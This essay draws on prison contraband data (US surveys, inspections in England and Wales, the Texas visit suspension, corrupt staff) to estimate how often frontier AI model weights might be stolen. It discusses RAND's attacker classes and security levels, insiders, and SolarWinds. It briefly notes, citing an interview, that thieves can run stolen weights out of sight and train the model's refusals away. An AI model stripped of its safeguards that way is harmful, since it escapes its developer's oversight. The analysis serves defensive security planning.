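# What contraband rates in maximum-security prisons suggest about containing AI model weights

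## Why compare model weights with prison contraband?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, keep the weights as files in guarded data centres and try to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the system meant to hold it. It is hard to predict from the record of AI companies alone how often they will fail, because frontier models are only a few years old, a handful of firms own them, and a competent thief leaves little trace.

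Prisons have worked on a comparable problem for far longer than data centres have, and they record their failures. Officers in high-security prisons search visitors, cells and post, keep the doors locked and watch the prisoners day and night. They still find contraband (anything prison rules forbid), chiefly drugs, phones and weapons. If contraband gets into places like that, it seems naive to expect a data centre to keep a file secure for ever. However, smugglers bring phones into prisons, whereas thieves take weights out of data centres, and the prisons that fail to keep phones out lose very few prisoners. Prison records therefore support a pessimistic forecast if one counts contraband and an optimistic one if one counts escapes. Governments also have records of failure in two other fields: classified work, where some people with security clearances leak or spy, and export controls on AI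 chips, which smugglers evade.

### The file and its copies

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them arithmetically with its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until those probabilities fit an enormous body of text. After that the weights stay fixed, and a computer can copy them like any other file.

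Engineers call each of the numbers a parameter. The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. For an imaginary model with one trillion parameters at two bytes apiece:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes

Storing each parameter in one byte, a common form of compression that loses some accuracy, would halve the file size. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a widely used study by the US research organisation RAND, also puts the largest models in the terabytes. A portable drive can hold two terabytes, and copying that much over a network link of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, would stretch that to 23 days if it allowed one megabyte per second. RAND says the file's size helps the defender because a large transfer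 is easier to notice or block. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the plan of its layers, and leave the building with it, but nobody can memorise a trillion parameters.

A company usually has more than one copy of its weights to guard. RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service that customers use, and an outside organisation running the model independently on its own machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the US nuclear weapons laboratory, became such a host when it began running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. An outside host may well have better security than the company, but it is still another place the weights could go missing from.

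Unlike most thefts, stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An officer can confiscate a phone, and police can recapture an escaped prisoner, but whoever has a stolen file can make more copies within hours, and nobody can then prove that every copy is gone. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

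The owner also loses any say over how people use the model. In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, explained that a company can monitor what customers do through its own service and train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model out of the company's sight and train the refusals away. The thief still needs computing power, some expertise and perhaps details of the architecture, but Nevo regards these as minor next to the cost of making the weights. According to RAND's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating roughly 750 words with a finished model of that period cost less than half a cent. Nevo also argued that if somebody could use a stolen model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that the company has a better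 one a few months later.

### Reasoning from base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable cases, per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for failure, such as the number of prisoners multiplied by the years they spent inside. To estimate a new case's failure rate, an analyst picks comparable cases, counts the failures, divides by the exposure and adjusts the result for how the new case differs. If a hypothetical prison holds 800 people for two years and staff find 400 phones in that time, the exposure is 800 × 2 = 1,600 prisoner-years, and the rate is 400 ÷ 1,600 = 0.25 phones found per prisoner-year.

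The rate of finds covers only the phones that staff discover, so it depends partly on how often they search. If the same staff searched twice as often and found 600 phones instead of 400, the rate would rise by half, though the prison might hold fewer phones than before. Prevalence, which is how much contraband is present or how many people use it, whether or not staff catch it, is more useful. Measuring it requires other methods, such as random drug tests.

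RAND met the same difficulty in computer security. Well-resourced intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected operations will therefore be too low.

Frontier weights are also difficult to assess because few companies have held them, and not for long. Suppose ten companies had each guarded a frontier model for five years without a theft, a total of 50 company-years. If the true risk were 6% per company per year, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or about 4.5%, so we could more or less rule that risk out. If the risk were 2%, the chance would be 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so we would learn very little from the clean record. Yet a 2% annual risk at each of ten companies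 would mean one theft every five years on average.

Expert opinion does not fill the gap either. Nevo said the people RAND consulted held a wide range of views on the most capable attackers. At the extremes, some thought standard industry practice was already enough to stop them, and others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought the evidence had disproved the optimists and that the pessimists somewhat overstated their case, which still leaves a wide range of possible answers.

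Another of Nevo's examples shows how a measured rate could help. Suppose a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees who have full access to the weights. The chance that none of them leaks is again 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. The calculation is sound if the 50 people decide independently, but Nevo chose 98% for the sake of argument and didn't specify a time period. With 99.99% confidence in each employee, the chance of a leak drops to 0.5%. The history of people with security clearances is a better guide than intuition to which figure is nearer the truth, because it concerns real employees over known periods.

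The method is only as good as the choice of comparison, and a poor choice is dangerous because the resulting number looks measured. Counting phones gives a very different answer from counting escaped prisoners. The adversaries also differ, since a foreign intelligence service poses a different test from a prisoner's friend with a few hundred pounds. A simpler mistake is to mix up the units. In the invented prison above, 0.25 finds per prisoner-year works out at 200 finds a year for the whole building. An analyst who used that figure to announce a 25% annual risk for "a data centre" would be treating a rate per person as a rate per building. Using several comparisons and stating each adjustment openly lets readers see which assumption most affects the answer, though it does not fix these problems.

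### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

Whether a file is secure depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, where each level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number.

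| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager running scripts from the internet | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker trying many targets at once | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
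| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | A ransomware gang, or a disgruntled researcher | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | An intelligence agency's routine theft of commercial secrets | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
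| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | One of the few operations a leading power cares about most | SL5: could plausibly thwart most such operations |

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whom someone else uses. RAND put insiders in the third class with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

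The definitions use the word "likely" without giving percentages, and they leave out how many attempts a company will face. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, spread over all their targets. If five of those targeted one company in a year, and its defences had a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%. So a company could meet a reasonable reading of SL4 and still lose its weights within a few years.

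Researchers have since extended the scale beyond weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the five attacker classes and wrote a parallel set of levels for the techniques and know-how used to build models. Such knowledge is harder to contain because it sits in documents, code and people's heads, and some of it could be passed on in a short conversation. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centres. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below SL3, well short of that standard. Anthropic disputes the assessment,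 saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems.

### What counts as a failure

People who disagree about leaks are often answering different questions: whether anything gets through, how often it does, or whether the thing that matters gets through. The answers differ for the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo described at length to Rodriguez. SolarWinds sells software that businesses use to manage their networks. From 2019, intruders whom investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in the company's updates, and 18,000 organisations installed it. The intruders then chose more than 200 of those organisations, about 1%, and planted malware there, including at Microsoft and several US government departments. Their access went unnoticed for about 14 months. The public still doesn't know most of what they took, and Nevo cautioned that getting some documents out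 of the Pentagon is far from getting all of them.

A single phone in a cell shows that contraband gets into a prison. Estimating how often this happens requires data on prevalence and exposure. Which breaches matter most depends on the prison's purpose, and if that is to keep dangerous people in, the figure to look at is escapes. AI companies also have minor leaks, such as an employee saying too much at a party or leaving a password exposed. Neither is a copy of the weights, but the password has more bearing on the chance of losing one. It may open several of the barriers to making a two-terabyte copy, while the remark got past none of them.

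## How much contraband is there in high-security prisons?

Officers in high-security prisons find plenty of contraband, and the best American data do not show that they find less than officers in other prisons. It is harder to say whether their prisons hold less, because most published figures count finds, which depend partly on how hard staff search. Random drug tests come closer to measuring prevalence, and the latest positive rates were 8% and 38% at two English prisons that hold some of the country's most dangerous men.

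### A survey of 301 American prisons

The United States has no national statistics on prison contraband. *Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) reports one of the first systematic attempts to collect data on it. The survey, conducted for a research organisation called the Urban Institute, went to nine state prison systems, and six took part: Arkansas, Florida, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. In late 2019 each system supplied 2018 figures for every adult prison it ran or paid a company to run. The data cover 301 prisons, about a fifth of the country's state prisons. Half of the 301 were maximum, close or high security, about a quarter were minimum or low, and the average prison held 986 people.

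The researchers counted a recovery whenever staff found contraband, whether or not anybody was punished for it. The average prison reported 33.6 recoveries of weapons, 31.0 of phones and 28.5 of drugs in the year. Some prisons reported none, while one reported 366 phone recoveries and one reported 585 weapon recoveries. For phones, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 53.7, well above the average. Counts cannot fall below zero, so a minority of prisons with very high numbers must be raising the average.

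There is some confusion about what the phone figure means. The same three researchers, in a companion report, Shukla, Peterson and Kim (2024), in *The Scope, Severity, and Interdiction of Contraband Cell Phones in Correctional Facilities*, give it as 31 phones per 1,000 incarcerated people, whereas the original table appears to give 31 per prison. The table has to be per prison. The researchers asked each prison for its total, and the maximum of 366 is one prison's count. The rate per 1,000 people comes out almost the same because the average prison held almost 1,000:

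30.97 recoveries ÷ 986 people × 1,000 = 31.4 recoveries per 1,000 people

These are also counts of incidents, not phones. An officer who finds three phones in one cell may record a single recovery, so the number of phones was probably higher.

### Does maximum security reduce the finds?

The averages mix all security levels together. To separate the effect of security from everything else that differs between prisons, Peterson and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Their model has this form:

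expected finds = e<sup>b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …</sup>

Each x is a feature of the prison, such as its population, its age, its ratio of security staff to prisoners or the number of methods it uses against contraband. Each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. For a yes-or-no feature such as maximum security, having the feature multiplies the expected number of finds by e<sup>b</sup>. The model is a negative binomial, which suits counts that vary widely. The simplest model for counts assumes that the variance (the standard deviation squared) equals the average, but for phones the variance was about 93 times the average.

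The model covered 282 of the prisons and gave these results for maximum security. The intervals are e raised to the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Type of find | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiplier | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contraband | 0.142 (0.239) | 1.15 | 0.72 to 1.84 |
| Drugs | 0.271 (0.271) | 1.31 | 0.77 to 2.23 |
| Phones | 0.305 (0.378) | 1.36 | 0.65 to 2.85 |
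| Weapons | 0.824 (0.326) | 2.28 | 1.20 to 4.32 |

A multiplier of 1 would mean no difference, and only the interval for weapons excludes it. Maximum-security prisons therefore reported significantly more weapons, but the differences in drugs, phones and the total were not significant. The interval for phones runs from about a third fewer finds to nearly three times as many, which is too wide to rule out a difference. Another analysis of the same 301 prisons, which examined a different set of features, found fewer drugs, weapons and phones at lower security levels.

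Stricter prisons may also search harder, so this doesn't prove that maximum security fails. Suppose one prison holds 100 phones and its officers find 30% of them, while a stricter prison holds 50 and its officers find 60%. Both report 30 finds, so a regression on finds would show no effect of security, even though the stricter prison has half as many phones.

The results for other prison features point to the same difficulty. Each additional countermeasure a prison used was associated with about 15% more contraband finds overall and 29% more phone finds. Peterson and colleagues suggest that prisons with a contraband problem adopt more countermeasures, and they warn that the number of finds reflects a prison's efforts against contraband as well as how much it has. Maximum-security prisons may also hold the people who most want a phone or a weapon and have the best contacts outside. The right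 comparison would be with the same prisoners under looser control, but a survey of different prisons in a single year can't provide it.

Phone finds are more direct evidence about containment than the higher count of weapons, because a phone has to come in from outside. On visits to 11 prisons and jails, Peterson and colleagues learned that prisoners make a large portion of contraband inside, for example by sharpening a toothbrush.

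### Counts from 20 states and from England and Wales

The companion report gives a phone count for more of the country. In March 2021, Shukla and colleagues sent a survey to all 50 state prison systems. Of the 31 that replied, 20 gave data complete and reliable enough to use. These 20 systems held more than 55% of the total prison population, and their staff recovered 25,840 phones in 2020, an average of 1,292 per state.

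Hardly any state was near that average. The totals ranged from 14 to 7,971 phones, and half the states reported 180 or fewer. Two states each reported more than 6,000, together accounting for over half of all the phones. Some of this variation is due to size, since states with more prisoners should find more phones. But size alone probably doesn't explain a 569-to-1 ratio between the highest and lowest totals, and the report doesn't measure how hard each state searched. 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, so it may not have been typical.

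England and Wales have a single prison service and a national series. HMPPS (2026), the government agency responsible for prisons and probation there, recorded 26,630 drug finds and 13,284 weapon finds in the year to March 2026. Staff also found 15,375 phones in 11,916 separate incidents. The agency's bulletin gives rates per 1,000 prisoners for protests but not for finds, so the population has to be worked out backwards. It reports 7,213 "incidents at height", such as prisoners climbing onto netting or roofs, and a rate of 82.6 per 1,000:

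7,213 ÷ 82.6 × 1,000 ≈ 87,300 prisoners

That gives 26,630 ÷ 87.3 = 305 drug finds per 1,000 prisoners over the year, and 15,375 ÷ 87.3 = 176 phones.

Belmarsh is a high-security prison in south-east London. Its Independent Monitoring Board (2025), a panel of members of the public whom the government appoints to monitor the prison, reported 57 phones, 206 drug finds and 151 weapons in the year to June 2025. The prison held between 700 and 730 men, so the table uses the midpoint, 715.

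| Finds per 1,000 prisoners in a year | Phones | Drugs | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US states, all security levels, 2018 | 31 | 29 | 34 |
| England and Wales, all security levels, to March 2026 | 136 incidents (176 phones) | 305 | 152 |
| Belmarsh, to June 2025 | 80 | 288 | 211 |

Prison staff in England and Wales recorded about ten times as many drug finds per prisoner as staff in American prisons. The two sets of figures come from different years and recording systems, so we can't safely infer that English and Welsh prisons contained ten times as many drugs. In 2022, HMPPS also changed how its staff record finds.

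Belmarsh's rate of finds was low only for phones, at roughly half the national figure. Its rate for drugs was close to the national one, and its rate for weapons was well above it. The low phone rate is also recent, as the board reports a 50% fall from the previous year. With about the same population, the previous year's rate would have been around 160 per 1,000, not far from the national rate. The board doesn't explain the fall, which could be due to fewer phones or less successful searching.

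Belmarsh is also much less closed off than its reputation suggests. At the end of the year, only 93 of its prisoners were in Category A, the highest security category in England and Wales, or provisionally in it. The prison also serves the courts, so 3,231 men passed through it in the year, and in June 2025 alone prisoners made more than 800 trips to and from court. The board notes that this traffic gives prisoners opportunities to pick up contraband. A high-security label is therefore a poor guide to how often people cross the boundary. The frequency of access matters for weights too, because a file that many staff use every day is more exposed than one in storage.

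### From finds to prevalence

The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports in *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) that HM Prison and Probation Service accepts that drug finds are "broadly proportionate to search activity". Recorded drug finds rose by 25% in 2024–25, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the prison service was getting better or worse at controlling drugs.

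Random drug testing avoids much of this problem. Each month a prison is supposed to test a random 5% of its prisoners, or 10% if it holds fewer than 400. Because the selection is random, the positive rate does not depend on whom officers suspect or how many cells they search. It estimates prevalence, the share of prisoners with detectable traces of drugs in their bodies at any one time.

The last national rate of positive drug tests that HMPPS considers robust is 21%, for 2017–18. If that rate still held, about 18,300 of today's 87,300 prisoners would test positive on an average day. Staff record about 73 drug finds a day (26,630 ÷ 365). These two numbers aren't enough to calculate an interception rate, because a single find may contain one dose or hundreds, but they show how much drug use can continue despite a record number of finds.

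England and Wales have had no robust national rate since then, for two reasons. The first is that the tests missed new drugs. The positive rate appeared to fall by a third, from 21.3% in 2017–18 to 17.7% and then 14.0% in the next two years. The National Audit Office reports that HMPPS attributes the fall to new psychoactive substances, synthetic drugs that the tests could not yet detect, so the fall is not good evidence that prisons had cut drug use. The agency has since added more drugs to the panel, though some gaps remain.

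The pandemic then cut the number of random tests from 54,047 in 2019–20 to 4,738 the following year. The total has since recovered to 56,679, more than in 2017–18, but the tests are spread unevenly across prisons. Only 82 prisons met their required level every month in the year to March 2026. HMPPS explains that a change in the national percentage could therefore reflect which prisons managed to do their tests rather than how many prisoners took drugs.

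Between August 2023 and March 2025, HMPPS tried testing the wastewater of 41 prisons for traces of drugs. Wastewater testing covers the whole prison, and prisoners cannot opt out. The National Audit Office found that the early results largely agreed with those of the random drug tests that prisons did carry out. Random test results for a particular prison are therefore still informative, even though the national average is no longer reliable. Both methods cover only drugs, and no comparable measure exists for phones or weapons.

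### Manchester and Long Lartin

In autumn 2024, HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which independently inspects places of detention, visited two of the most secure prisons in England. Long Lartin holds Category A and B men, most serving more than ten years. Manchester is formally a Category B training prison, one level below Category A, but it also holds some Category A prisoners and has a unit for exceptionally disruptive men.

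HM Inspectorate of Prisons reported in *Drones dropping drugs and weapons into high security prisons are a threat* that protective netting and CCTV had fallen into disrepair at two prisons, Manchester and Long Lartin. At Manchester, prisoners were burning holes in supposedly secure windows so that drones could keep delivering to them, and 39% of mandatory drug tests were positive. At Long Lartin, 27% of mandatory tests were positive, and half of the prisoners who answered the inspectors' survey said drugs and alcohol were easy to get.

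When inspectors returned to Manchester in January 2026, the governor had assigned four extra staff to intercept drone deliveries, a specialist search team had grown, and finds had risen substantially. Yet HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Manchester* (2026) reports that 38% of drug tests were positive in the year to November 2025, practically the same rate as before. The prison service had replaced only a handful of windows, and work on grilles and CCTV was still progressing slowly. Manchester is a clear example of finds and prevalence moving separately. The rise in finds could have meant that the problem was getting worse or that the prison was bringing it under control, but the drug tests suggest that neither was happening.

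Some caution about "the same" is in order. Manchester holds about 550 men, so the minimum of 5% a month comes to 330 tests a year. If each test were an independent draw, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 330) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points either way

A difference of less than about 7 points between two such rates could easily be chance, so the extra searching may have reduced drug use a little without the tests detecting it. Inspectors also found that managers often moved the testing staff to other duties, and fewer tests would mean a wider margin of error.

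Long Lartin did much better. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Long Lartin* (2026) records that its rate of positive drug tests had fallen from 27% to 8% by the inspection of February and March 2026. Even with only 200 tests a year, a fall that large would hardly ever happen by chance. The prison had installed wires to stop drones, acted firmly against corrupt staff and closed one wing, which drones had been targeting, for refurbishment. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Prisoners switching to drugs that the tests don't cover could also have lowered the rate, as happened nationally before the pandemic, but inspectors credited the prison with cutting supply.

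The prison's security category stayed the same, but the condition of its defences changed, and the positive rate fell by more than two-thirds in about a year and a half. This complicates using prisons to forecast how well a data centre will contain its weights. The leak rate depends on maintenance, such as repairing the netting, and the security category describes only what the controls are meant to achieve.

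### How wide the range is

Other high-security prisons had similar faults to Manchester and Long Lartin. In HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), Charlie Taylor, then Chief Inspector, described worrying security failings across the long-term high-security prisons, including poorly trained staff, broken CCTV, missing netting and windows that prisoners could easily breach. At Swaleside, another prison in that group, 34% of drug tests were positive, but so many prisoners refused the test that managers thought the true figure was closer to 50%. Prisoners who refuse are more likely than others to have taken drugs. If every refuser had taken them, about a quarter of those selected would have had to refuse for the true figure to be 50%.

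Rates in prisons outside the high-security group vary just as widely. Liverpool, which takes men straight from the courts, had a positive rate of 46%. In evidence to Parliament, HM Inspectorate of Prisons gave rates of 42% at Rochester and 53% at Hindley, where the figure later rose to 59% over six months. In one month it reached 77%, although a single month's sample at a prison of 600 would be only 30 people. Inspectors chose which prisons to report on, so averaging these rates would not give a national rate. But they show that a high-security prison's rate can be far lower than an ordinary prison's, as Long Lartin's was, or hardly lower.

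Prisoners' accounts don't show drugs becoming scarcer as security tightens either. In the Inspectorate's surveys, 57% of men in Category B training prisons said drugs were easy to get, compared with 41% of men in all types of prison. The National Audit Office found that prisoners in open prisons, which have the lightest physical security, were 10 percentage points less likely to say drugs were easy to get than those in training and resettlement prisons. Open prisons hold people whom the authorities trust not to walk away, and many of them have a release date they don't want to put at risk.

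The lowest rate that the Chief Inspector reported was at Warren Hill in Suffolk, a prison two levels below Category A. Only 3% of drug tests there were positive, although drug recovery services were supporting a third of the men. Long-serving prisoners apply to go there, and inspectors credited the low rate to the prison's focus on rehabilitation and its clear consequences for bad behaviour. The rate is therefore better evidence of what the prisoners wanted than of how well physical security kept drugs out.

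## How does contraband get in, and what happens when one route is closed?

Visitors, staff and returning prisoners carry contraband into prisons, and it also arrives by mail, by drone or thrown over the fence. Nobody has reliably measured how much arrives by each route. The best evidence on closing routes comes from Texas, which restricted mail and stopped visits in March 2020. Officers found drugs about as often in 2020 as in 2019, even though the state held about 16% fewer prisoners. Staff smuggling is the most likely explanation, because staff still came in every day and had largely stopped searching one another at the gate, but the Texas figures can't prove it.

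### What prison managers and court records show

Peterson and colleagues asked the 301 prisons in their survey how much of a problem each route had been in 2018. Administrators and staff answered, so the results are opinions, some of them about colleagues. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison Contraband* uses court records instead. It covers 852 people whom federal courts sentenced for contraband offences in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, and records how each item got in.

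| Route | Prisons calling it "a big problem" | Prisons calling it "not a problem" | Federal drug cases | Federal phone cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 38% | 12% | 38% | 10% |
| Letters and packages | 22% | 22% | 23% | 7% |
| Staff | 6% (security), 8% (other) | 28% (security), 34% (other) | 18% | 39% |
| Over or through the fence, including drones | 26% | 50% | 5% | 29% |
| Prisoners arriving or returning | 23% | 45% | 8% | 3% |

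The federal columns leave out homemade items and a few minor categories. Visitors rank first in both sources, except for phones in the federal cases. The sources differ most over staff. Few prisons in the survey called staff a big problem, but staff brought in more of the phones in the federal cases than anyone else. The survey's wording explains some of the gap, because the question covered contraband of every kind and another 65% of prisons called security staff "somewhat of a problem". Prisoners had made 97% of the weapons in the federal cases themselves, so very few weapons came in by these routes.

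The federal phone percentages also appear to rest on only 70 of the 407 phone cases. Each percentage matches a whole number out of 70 (27 ÷ 70 = 38.6% for staff, for example), and those whole numbers add up to exactly 70. The drug percentages fit 206 of 296 cases in the same way. So the researchers apparently knew the route in about 70% of drug cases but only 17% of phone cases. This difference makes sense given where officers found the contraband. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Special Edition Quick Facts* (2025), they found about 27% of the drugs in visiting rooms, where the route is obvious, and almost 90% of the phones inside the secure area, where a prisoner could have got one from anybody. Court records therefore overstate the routes that officers watch most closely. They are also weak evidence about maximum security, because 38% of the cases came from a single prison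 complex in Arkansas and fewer than 10% from high-security federal prisons.

Better record-keeping would help show how contraband gets into prisons. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contraband Interdiction Efforts* (2016) describes items coming in with staff, with prisoners who work outside the secure area, over fences and by drone, but doesn't rank these routes. The bureau's database was too unreliable to rank them. Some entries omitted where staff had found an item or whom they had taken it from, and one gave the location as a lieutenant's office when the item had come from a prisoner's locker.

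Officials and reporters in Georgia disagree about who is to blame for contraband. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hundreds of GA prison employees had a lucrative side hustle* (2023), the state says that prisoners' friends, relatives and gang associates supply most of it, while the newspaper counts hundreds of employees involved. The Georgia Department of Corrections' *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* lists 238 arrests by the prison system's dog teams: 225 of civilians, nine of staff and four of prisoners. These figures seem to support the state, but a dog team working around the outside of a prison will mostly meet outsiders. Arrests also count people rather than deliveries, and an employee can make many deliveries before anyone notices. One Georgia officer admitted to smuggling since joining as a cadet 14 months earlier.

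The importance of each route also varies from prison to prison. Half of the 301 prisons had no trouble with contraband coming over the fence, and a quarter had a lot. Peterson and colleagues visited Florida prisons that were vulnerable because they had large open yards close to public roads, with trees for cover. Drones had become the main worry at the two English prisons in the previous section. In Georgia, staff reported 284 drone sightings in fiscal 2023 and seized 65 drones.

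### Texas closes two routes

Texas officials had long blamed prisoners' families for bringing in drugs. In early March 2020 the state's prison system introduced a programme called Inspect 2 Protect, which put more drug-sniffing dogs on duty on visiting days. It also limited most mail to plain white paper and a few photographs, to stop people from sending in drug-soaked paper disguised as greeting cards. Two weeks later the system suspended all visits for a year because of the coronavirus.

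The Texas Tribune's *Texas prisons stopped in-person visits and limited mail. Drugs got in anyway*, an investigation with the non-profit newsroom The Marshall Project, compared the agency's figures for 2019 and 2020. Officers found drugs in common areas 2,301 times in 2019 and 2,297 times in 2020. With 16% fewer prisoners, the change per prisoner is:

(2,297 ÷ 2,301) ÷ 0.84 = 1.19, a rise of 19%

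The number of prisoners disciplined for drugs rose 18%, from 1,666 to 1,960, or 40% after adjusting for the smaller prison population. The per-prisoner increases may be somewhat too high. If the population fell steadily through the year and was 16% lower only at the end, the average was about 8% lower, and finds per prisoner rose by about 8.5%. Either way, there is no sign of the fall officials hoped for.

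We can estimate roughly how large that fall should have been from federal court records, in which visitors brought in 38% of the drugs. If the same share held in Texas, stopping visits for about 80% of the year should have cut the supply by about 30% (0.38 × 0.8), even before counting the mail rules. Either visitors had brought in a much smaller share in Texas, or other people made up the difference. A dozen or more people who had lived or worked in Texas prisons that year told the reporters that the main source was staff.

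Prison officials thought the programme was working. Their spokesman said that fewer prisoners had tested positive in random drug tests and that dogs and staff had stopped more suspicious mail. The drug test claim is worth taking seriously because random tests are a better guide to prevalence than the amount of contraband found. But the article gives no numbers for it, and drug tests can miss synthetic drugs, as they did in England.

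Other things changed besides the closures. Half a dozen employees said that officers had largely stopped searching each other at the front gate, partly to avoid infection and partly because there were too few of them. One Gulf Coast officer said that before the pandemic, staff had gone through airport-style metal detectors and pat-downs. Texas thus relaxed its control over staff in the same months that it closed the routes used by families and friends. Prisoners may also have wanted more drugs during a frightening year without visits. A comparison with similar prisons that had kept visits open could have separated these effects, but Texas suspended visits everywhere.

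One search found items that could hardly have come by post. In January 2021, officers locked down the Stiles Unit in Beaumont and found drugs, jars of alcohol and 74 phones. The agency removed 15 employees over the incident, including 12 guards, but prosecutors had charged nobody when the article appeared.

The figures from the year without visits show that a prison can stay well supplied without them, but visitors may still have been an important source before 2020. John Whitmire, who chaired the state senate's criminal justice committee, therefore went too far when he concluded from that year that "it's not families that are bringing in drugs". Mail also remains a route. In 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that 385 of the roughly 450,000 books sent to Texas prisons the year before, about one in 1,200, had tested positive for drugs. Officials traced none of the 385 to staff, and in April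 2026 they banned hardback and used books sent directly to prisoners.

### What a delivery is worth

Officers in Texas started on about $36,000 a year and could earn at most $45,000. One prisoner said guards usually made $1,000 for each package, whether it held drugs, phones or SIM cards. At that rate, three deliveries a month would bring in $36,000 a year, doubling a new officer's pay. Whoever paid the guards could afford the fee because a phone sold for $800 to $1,500 inside.

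Pay in Georgia was similar. The Valdosta Daily Times article *Corrections commissioner* reported that a proposed $5,000 raise would bring the lowest starting salary to $36,044, or $39,144 at the state's strictest prisons. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found an officer who had received $7,000 over four months and another who expected $10,000 for a single delivery. A lieutenant with 22 years' service and a $52,000 salary took $2,500 three times because he had fallen behind on his mortgage and car payments.

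Some officers smuggle for reasons other than money. Some of the Georgia officers said they had smuggled for prisoners they regarded as friends or partners, and gangs recruited others before they applied for the job. Senior staff have been implicated too. The newspaper counted at least a dozen officers ranked sergeant or higher among those the state had arrested or dismissed, and prosecutors charged a warden with taking bribes from a smuggling ring.

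Staff can also sell information. An officer at the prison that houses Georgia's death row admitted accepting money to warn a condemned man about upcoming searches. Such warnings are especially damaging because they weaken the searches meant to catch everyone else's contraband.

Staff vacancies make smuggling easier. Texas was more than 5,000 officers short for much of 2020, and about half the posts were empty at several prisons. In Georgia, the officer vacancy rate reached 55% in fiscal 2022. A prison that short of staff has trouble turning down doubtful applicants and has few officers to spare for searches.

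### How many staff smuggle?

Shukla and colleagues asked state prison systems how many security staff they had punished over contraband phones in 2020. The 15 systems that answered the question on dismissals had dismissed an average of 30 each, but the median was one. A single system had dismissed 403, about 90% of the total. Administrative sanctions had an average of 140, a median of three and a maximum of 1,407. The average number of staff charged or arrested was 14, and the median was one. We can't tell from these numbers whether corruption is extremely concentrated or most systems seldom catch it.

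A rate requires a count of employees as well. Between 2018 and September 2023, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution identified at least 360 arrests of Georgia prison employees over contraband, and 25 more cases in which the state fired the employee without an arrest. The Georgia Department of Corrections' *Fiscal Year 2021 Annual Report* and its 2023 successor give the number of full-time employees at the end of each June from 2019 to 2023:

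(9,169 + 8,158 + 6,879 + 6,169 + 6,397) ÷ 5 ≈ 7,354 employees

7,354 × 5.7 years ≈ 41,900 employee-years

(360 + 25) ÷ 41,900 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9% of employees a year

Staff numbers were falling, so there were probably more employees in 2018 than this average assumes, which would lower the rate slightly. A list from the department implies a similar rate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained the list through a records request and counted 195 job-related arrests of employees from January 2020 to June 2022, 69 of them involving drugs. The department averaged about 7,070 employees over that period, so the annual arrest rate was 1.1% for all offences and 0.4% for drugs. The 0.9% rate includes phones and tobacco as well as drugs, so a value between those two is plausible.

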